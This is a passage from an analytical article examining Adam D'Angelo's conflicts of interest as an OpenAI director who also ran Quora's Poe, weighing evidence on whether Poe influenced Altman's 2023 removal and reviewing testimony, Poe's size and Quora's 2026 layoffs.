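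There is no public sign that either agency pursued D'Angelo. The agencies rarely enforced section 8 for decades and became more active only under the Biden administration, according to National Law Review. The 2025 filing also argued that an interlock can be an unfair method of competition under the FTC Act, but that theory had limited support within the FTC. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that he would have left it out, and a second commissioner joined his statement. In 2026, the judge accepted a jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

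### OpenAI's policy and Bret Taylor's promise

In his November statement, Altman predicted that a successful OpenAI would have complicated relationships with many organisations, and so would face more conflicts of this kind. OpenAI planned to handle them through full disclosure, with the board deciding each case. On 8 March 2024, two months after the Quora deal, the board adopted a new conflict-of-interest policy, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman returns to board after investigation*. The policy's text does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers directors who run competing businesses or only those whose companies sign contracts with OpenAI, or whether a director may decide for himself when to withdraw from a discussion.

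The change in the board's size that day probably did more to make recusal workable. *OpenAI the board expands* quotes the announcement that Altman would rejoin with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. With D'Angelo and Taylor both out of the room, five people could still vote instead of one. (Simo's company had built ChatGPT into its app, so she was a customer as well.)

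Taylor's position as chair is the closest comparison with D'Angelo's. He told Robison that his job at OpenAI was governance, not daily operations, and that his startup Sierra was OpenAI's customer rather than a direct competitor. D'Angelo could have made a similar case for Poe. OpenAI was evidently willing to let a director run an AI company and recuse himself, so D'Angelo was not getting special treatment in early 2024. But Taylor's claim that he had no inherent conflict was easier to believe, because Sierra sold to businesses while Poe competed with ChatGPT for ordinary subscribers.

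Taylor also made his promise publicly and in his own name, before most of the occasions when he might have to keep it. Altman's statement seems to be the only public account of any recusal by D'Angelo. No minutes, dates or subjects have emerged, so outsiders cannot check whether D'Angelo left the room when OpenAI's directors discussed GPTs, or whether they discussed GPTs at all before the company announced them.

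## Whether Poe influenced Altman's removal, and whether it became a serious rival

According to one theory, D'Angelo voted to remove Altman out of revenge, or at least without objectivity, because OpenAI had copied Poe, his company's best hope. The vote came eleven days after OpenAI announced GPTs.

The theory spread on X within days of the removal and doesn't seem to have had a prominent author. It appealed to people partly because the board had accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving an example, so they looked for an explanation themselves.

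If Poe swayed D'Angelo's vote, that would have been enough to affect the outcome, even if he persuaded no one else. Without him, the other three directors who voted against Altman would have been only half of the six-member board. This makes the theory hard to test, because most of what has come out since concerns those three.

### When the directors' doubts began

Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, as part of Musk's 2024 lawsuit alleging that Altman and OpenAI had betrayed the organisation's nonprofit mission. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, parts of which are posted on the forum LessWrong, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year" before it happened. That dates his doubts to about November 2022, before Quora had announced Poe and a year before OpenAI announced GPTs.

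He had waited because removal was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession. Sutskever could not remember which, but in 2023 they were Hoffman, the technology executive Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd. The board shrank from nine members to six by July, and four votes became a majority. This explains fairly well why the dismissal came in the second half of 2023, whatever happened to Poe. (If Altman did push Hoffman out over a conflict of interest, he helped to create the board that dismissed him.)

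D'Angelo was probably reacting to complaints about Altman that Sutskever had first raised in conversation with him, Toner and McCauley. After some of these discussions, D'Angelo, or possibly all three together, asked Sutskever to collect supporting screenshots. Sutskever sent the three a 52-page memo as a disappearing email. It opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. Sutskever thought the right response was "termination". The request for screenshots is consistent with D'Angelo being either a careful director or one looking for a pretext. Sutskever could not recall when the request came, so it is not known whether it was before or after 6 November.

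The evidence was thin. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and that he did not check her accounts with the other people involved. He knew of no director who had spoken to them either. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. But D'Angelo had been a director of Asana since December 2008, according to Asana's *Adam D’Angelo*, so someone who believes the Poe theory could reasonably ask why a director with his experience went along with the process.

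A simpler explanation for the haste is that Altman might have blocked his removal if the directors had waited. Sutskever said he kept the memo from Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". Altman was also trying to get Toner off the board, which Sutskever admitted he had supported at one point. If an ally of Altman's had replaced her, the directors who wanted him gone would have had only three of the six votes.

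Toner also dated the serious discussions to about the same time. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports a May 2024 podcast interview in which she said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it. She said he began lying to other directors about her after she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. By then, she said, the board was "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him". She said that all four, including D'Angelo, had concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

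Toner's account is evidence against the theory that Poe influenced D'Angelo's vote, since she took part in the discussions and gave a different reason for it. She has an interest in making the decision look principled, and she could report only what D'Angelo told her. But her description of him fits what a former Quora employee told The Information in November 2023, which was that D'Angelo's trust was hard to earn and could be lost quickly.

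### What D'Angelo knew about GPTs

The dates count against the theory only if D'Angelo learned about GPTs at roughly the same time as the public. As a director, he might have heard about them in September, so discussions in October could have followed the threat to Poe.

OpenAI's board does not seem to have heard much about products in advance. Toner said the directors found out about ChatGPT on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported in The Verge's live coverage that she repeated this at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026 and added, "I was used to the board not being very informed". If GPTs were handled the same way, D'Angelo learned of them on 6 November, when the discussions about firing Altman were probably well under way.

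But this possibility also allows for a weaker version of the theory that is much harder to dismiss. Suppose D'Angelo already doubted Altman's honesty, and then discovered that OpenAI had prepared a direct competitor to Poe without telling its board. He could sincerely have seen this as another case of Altman withholding information from directors. Yet OpenAI had good reason to keep the plan from him, because he ran the company it would compete with. He would have had a complaint about the same event both as a director and as Quora's chief executive, and he might not have been able to say how much each influenced him.

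The stronger claim, that D'Angelo removed Altman to protect Poe, makes little commercial sense. OpenAI had already announced GPTs, and a new chief executive would have had good reason to go ahead with them. Murati, the board's first choice as interim chief executive, had been overseeing the company's products. Quora also depended on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI came close to losing almost all its staff in the crisis.

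D'Angelo's conduct over the following weekend also suggests that he was not acting in Poe's interest. Sutskever testified that on 18 or 19 November the board discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever opposed it, but recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and that none was unsupportive. The merger would have combined two of Poe's most important suppliers, weakening Quora's bargaining power and giving its customers less reason to want several models in one place. A director who was voting in Poe's interest should have objected. The evidence is modest, because it rests on Sutskever's memory of a brief discussion and because a merged company led by Anthropic might have focused less on consumer products, leaving more room for Poe.

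### The WilmerHale review and the trial

The law firm WilmerHale conducted the first formal inquiry into the removal. A special committee of OpenAI's new board, made up of Taylor and Summers but not D'Angelo, hired the firm in December 2023. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with members of the previous board. OpenAI published a summary on 8 March 2024, but not the full report.

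WilmerHale concluded that the board removed Altman because their relationship had broken down and they had lost trust in each other. It ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances and its statements to investors, customers or business partners as causes. It also found that the directors had believed the removal would ease internal management problems and had not expected it to destabilise the company. WilmerHale judged that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

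WilmerHale's finding about what the directors believed is the most useful one here, because the firm had interviewed them and seen their documents. But the published list of rejected explanations does not include directors' outside businesses, and "loss of trust" describes the result without fully explaining it. Taylor and Summers, the firm's clients on the committee, also sat with D'Angelo on a three-member board throughout the review. If the lawyers had found that he acted for Quora's benefit, Taylor and Summers would have had a strong reason to ask him to leave, and he stayed. That counts in his favour, but less than a published finding would have.

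The trial of Musk's lawsuit began in Oakland in April 2026 and produced more testimony about Altman's honesty. According to Robertson and Lopatto, Toner testified that the dismissal began when Sutskever approached her, and that a "pattern of behavior" led to it rather than any single act. Asked whether she had found Altman candid by the autumn of 2023, Murati paused for a long time and answered "not always", according to a reporter's account reproduced in Futurism's *Under Oath*. She agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against each other. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported similar criticism from former directors, and DW reported that Musk's lawyer cited one former director's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying". Altman rejected that picture of him, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself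 as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026).

These witnesses are less independent than they look, because Murati supplied most of the material in Sutskever's memo. That matters a great deal for judging whether Altman deserved to be dismissed, but less for judging the directors' motives, since they could have believed Murati and voted in good faith even if she was wrong.

Nobody seems to have been asked about Poe under oath in the testimony that is public. This is weak evidence that the subject never came up, because the posted transcript covers fewer than 30 of the more than 350 pages of Sutskever's deposition, and the court unsealed other depositions only in part. It is unclear whether D'Angelo gave evidence at all. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) does not name him among the witnesses, but its list is incomplete.

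The lawyers also had little reason to raise the subject. Musk's side wanted the jury to think that the board had removed Altman for dishonesty, and evidence that a director had a commercial grudge would have weakened that argument. OpenAI's lawyer looked for ulterior motives in Toner, asking Sutskever about her links to Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, and who had proposed the merger. The lawyer had little reason to question D'Angelo's motives, because he was still an OpenAI director. The verdict for OpenAI doesn't show whether Poe played a part either, because the jury was deciding on Musk's claims, not on why the board had acted.

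The evidence about why Altman was dismissed concerns his relations with Sutskever, Toner and Murati, and it can explain the dismissal without Poe. There is much less evidence about what D'Angelo was thinking, and he seems to have given no detailed public account of his own.

### Poe's size compared with ChatGPT's

Poe was a small rival even at the time of the crisis. It had roughly one million monthly users, while OpenAI said on 6 November 2023 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. ChatGPT probably had more than a hundred times as many monthly users as Poe, since a weekly count misses people who visit only once or twice a month.

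The gap then grew. By October 2025 ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. The analytics service Semrush estimated that Poe's website received about 8.04 million visits in August 2026. Even if every visit came from a different person, that would be about 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users ten months earlier. The estimate leaves out people who used Poe only through its apps, but including them would hardly bring Poe's audience close to ChatGPT's.

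In an undated job advertisement, *Staff Full Stack Software Engineer*, Quora promised work on features that would "serve millions of people every day". The Semrush figure works out at roughly 260,000 website visits a day. These could both be true only if most of Poe's use was in the apps, or if Poe was much busier when Quora wrote the advertisement.

Poe did better than OpenAI on payments to creators. Quora does not appear to have published how much it paid creators in total, but Poe had a working payment scheme that any eligible creator could join. OpenAI tested payments to some GPT makers in March 2024 but seems never to have extended them to makers in general. In October 2025 it introduced apps that run inside ChatGPT, which outside companies build with a new set of developer tools. These apps took over much of the role OpenAI had planned for GPTs.

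The GPT Store did not become the threat that, under the motive theory, D'Angelo saw in it. OpenAI did not outbid Poe for creators and didn't need to, because ChatGPT kept improving, as did the apps that Anthropic, Google and others offered directly to the public, often with a free version. Someone who wanted to compare ChatGPT's answer with Claude's could use Claude's own app. Too few people seem to have thought it worth paying Poe to have all the models in one place.

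D'Angelo could therefore probably have done OpenAI little commercial harm by favouring Poe. KTVU gave OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion at the time of the verdict in May 2026, about 1,700 times Quora's in the 2024 deal. Quora's size did not remove the risk to OpenAI's confidential information, because a small company can make good use of a large one's plans. Poe's later weakness also does not show that D'Angelo was indifferent to GPTs in November 2023. Nobody knew then how the store would turn out, and a small company has more to fear from a large rival's launch than the large company has from the small one's.

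### Quora's cuts in 2026

In 2026 Quora laid off staff on Poe's teams, along with administrative staff who served both Poe and the question-and-answer site, which was profitable. D'Angelo announced the cuts in a post on Quora's blog, which Laffaz's *Quora Cuts Staff Across Teams* quotes. He wrote that "Poe had been funding its growth with support from Quora" and that it was now time for it to "stand on its own financially".

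D'Angelo did not say how many people lost their jobs. InterviewPal's *Quora Layoffs* (2026), a page on a layoff tracker, estimates 50 to 150, but this is little more than a guess. The page dates the layoffs to Monday, 20 April 2026, whereas Laffaz reports that D'Angelo announced them on a Friday, so the exact day may be wrong, though the month is probably right.

The decision came about 27 months after the Andreessen Horowitz deal. At $20 million a year, the low end of D'Angelo's April 2024 forecast, payments for bots alone would have totaled $45 million by then. Subscriptions would have covered some of this, and Quora has not said how much of the $75 million was left. Laffaz takes "support from Quora" to mean the website's profits, but it might include the investment itself, since Quora raised that money for Poe. Either way, Poe was still not supporting itself more than three years after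 it opened to the public.

D'Angelo presented the change as a way to keep both products financially independent, not as a retreat from AI. That may be fair, since a smaller Poe that covers its costs could last longer than a larger one that depends on a subsidy. But it would have less to spend on attracting creators, which was the main purpose of the 2024 investment.

### D'Angelo's roles now

In November 2026 D'Angelo stepped down as Quora's chief executive after 17 years and became executive chair of its board. John Peacock succeeded him, Quora announced in a blog post. D'Angelo appears to remain a director of OpenAI.

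The change removes part of the conflict, because D'Angelo no longer has to decide what Poe offers, what it charges and whom to hire for it while knowing OpenAI's plans. But as executive chair he leads the board that appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and executive chairs, unlike ordinary chairs, usually keep a role in management. He still sees Quora's confidential plans and owes the company a duty of loyalty. The title may also give him more power at Quora than it usually would. One former employee told The Information that employees "never" persuaded D'Angelo to change his position, and Peacock now has to work under him.

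D'Angelo also presumably keeps his shares. TechCrunch reported in May 2012 that he had put $20 million of his own money into Quora at a $400 million valuation. (Balasinorwala and Schultz, in their profile for Contrary Research, attribute this investment to Cheever, but TechCrunch was writing at the time and is probably right.) The investment bought about 5% of the company, on top of his founder's shares. Later funding rounds would have diluted that stake to a little under 4%, worth less than $20 million at the January 2024 valuation. His founder's shares are probably worth much more, and all his shares rise in value if Poe does well.

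D'Angelo's new title also does not settle the question under section 8 of the Clayton Act, because he is still on Quora's board. One objection to applying section 8 has weakened because OpenAI converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. If D'Angelo also sits on that corporation's board, a court would no longer need to decide whether a limited liability company counts as a "corporation." Poe's sales would still have to be large enough for section 8 to apply, which is less likely after the cuts than it was when Quora raised the $75 million.
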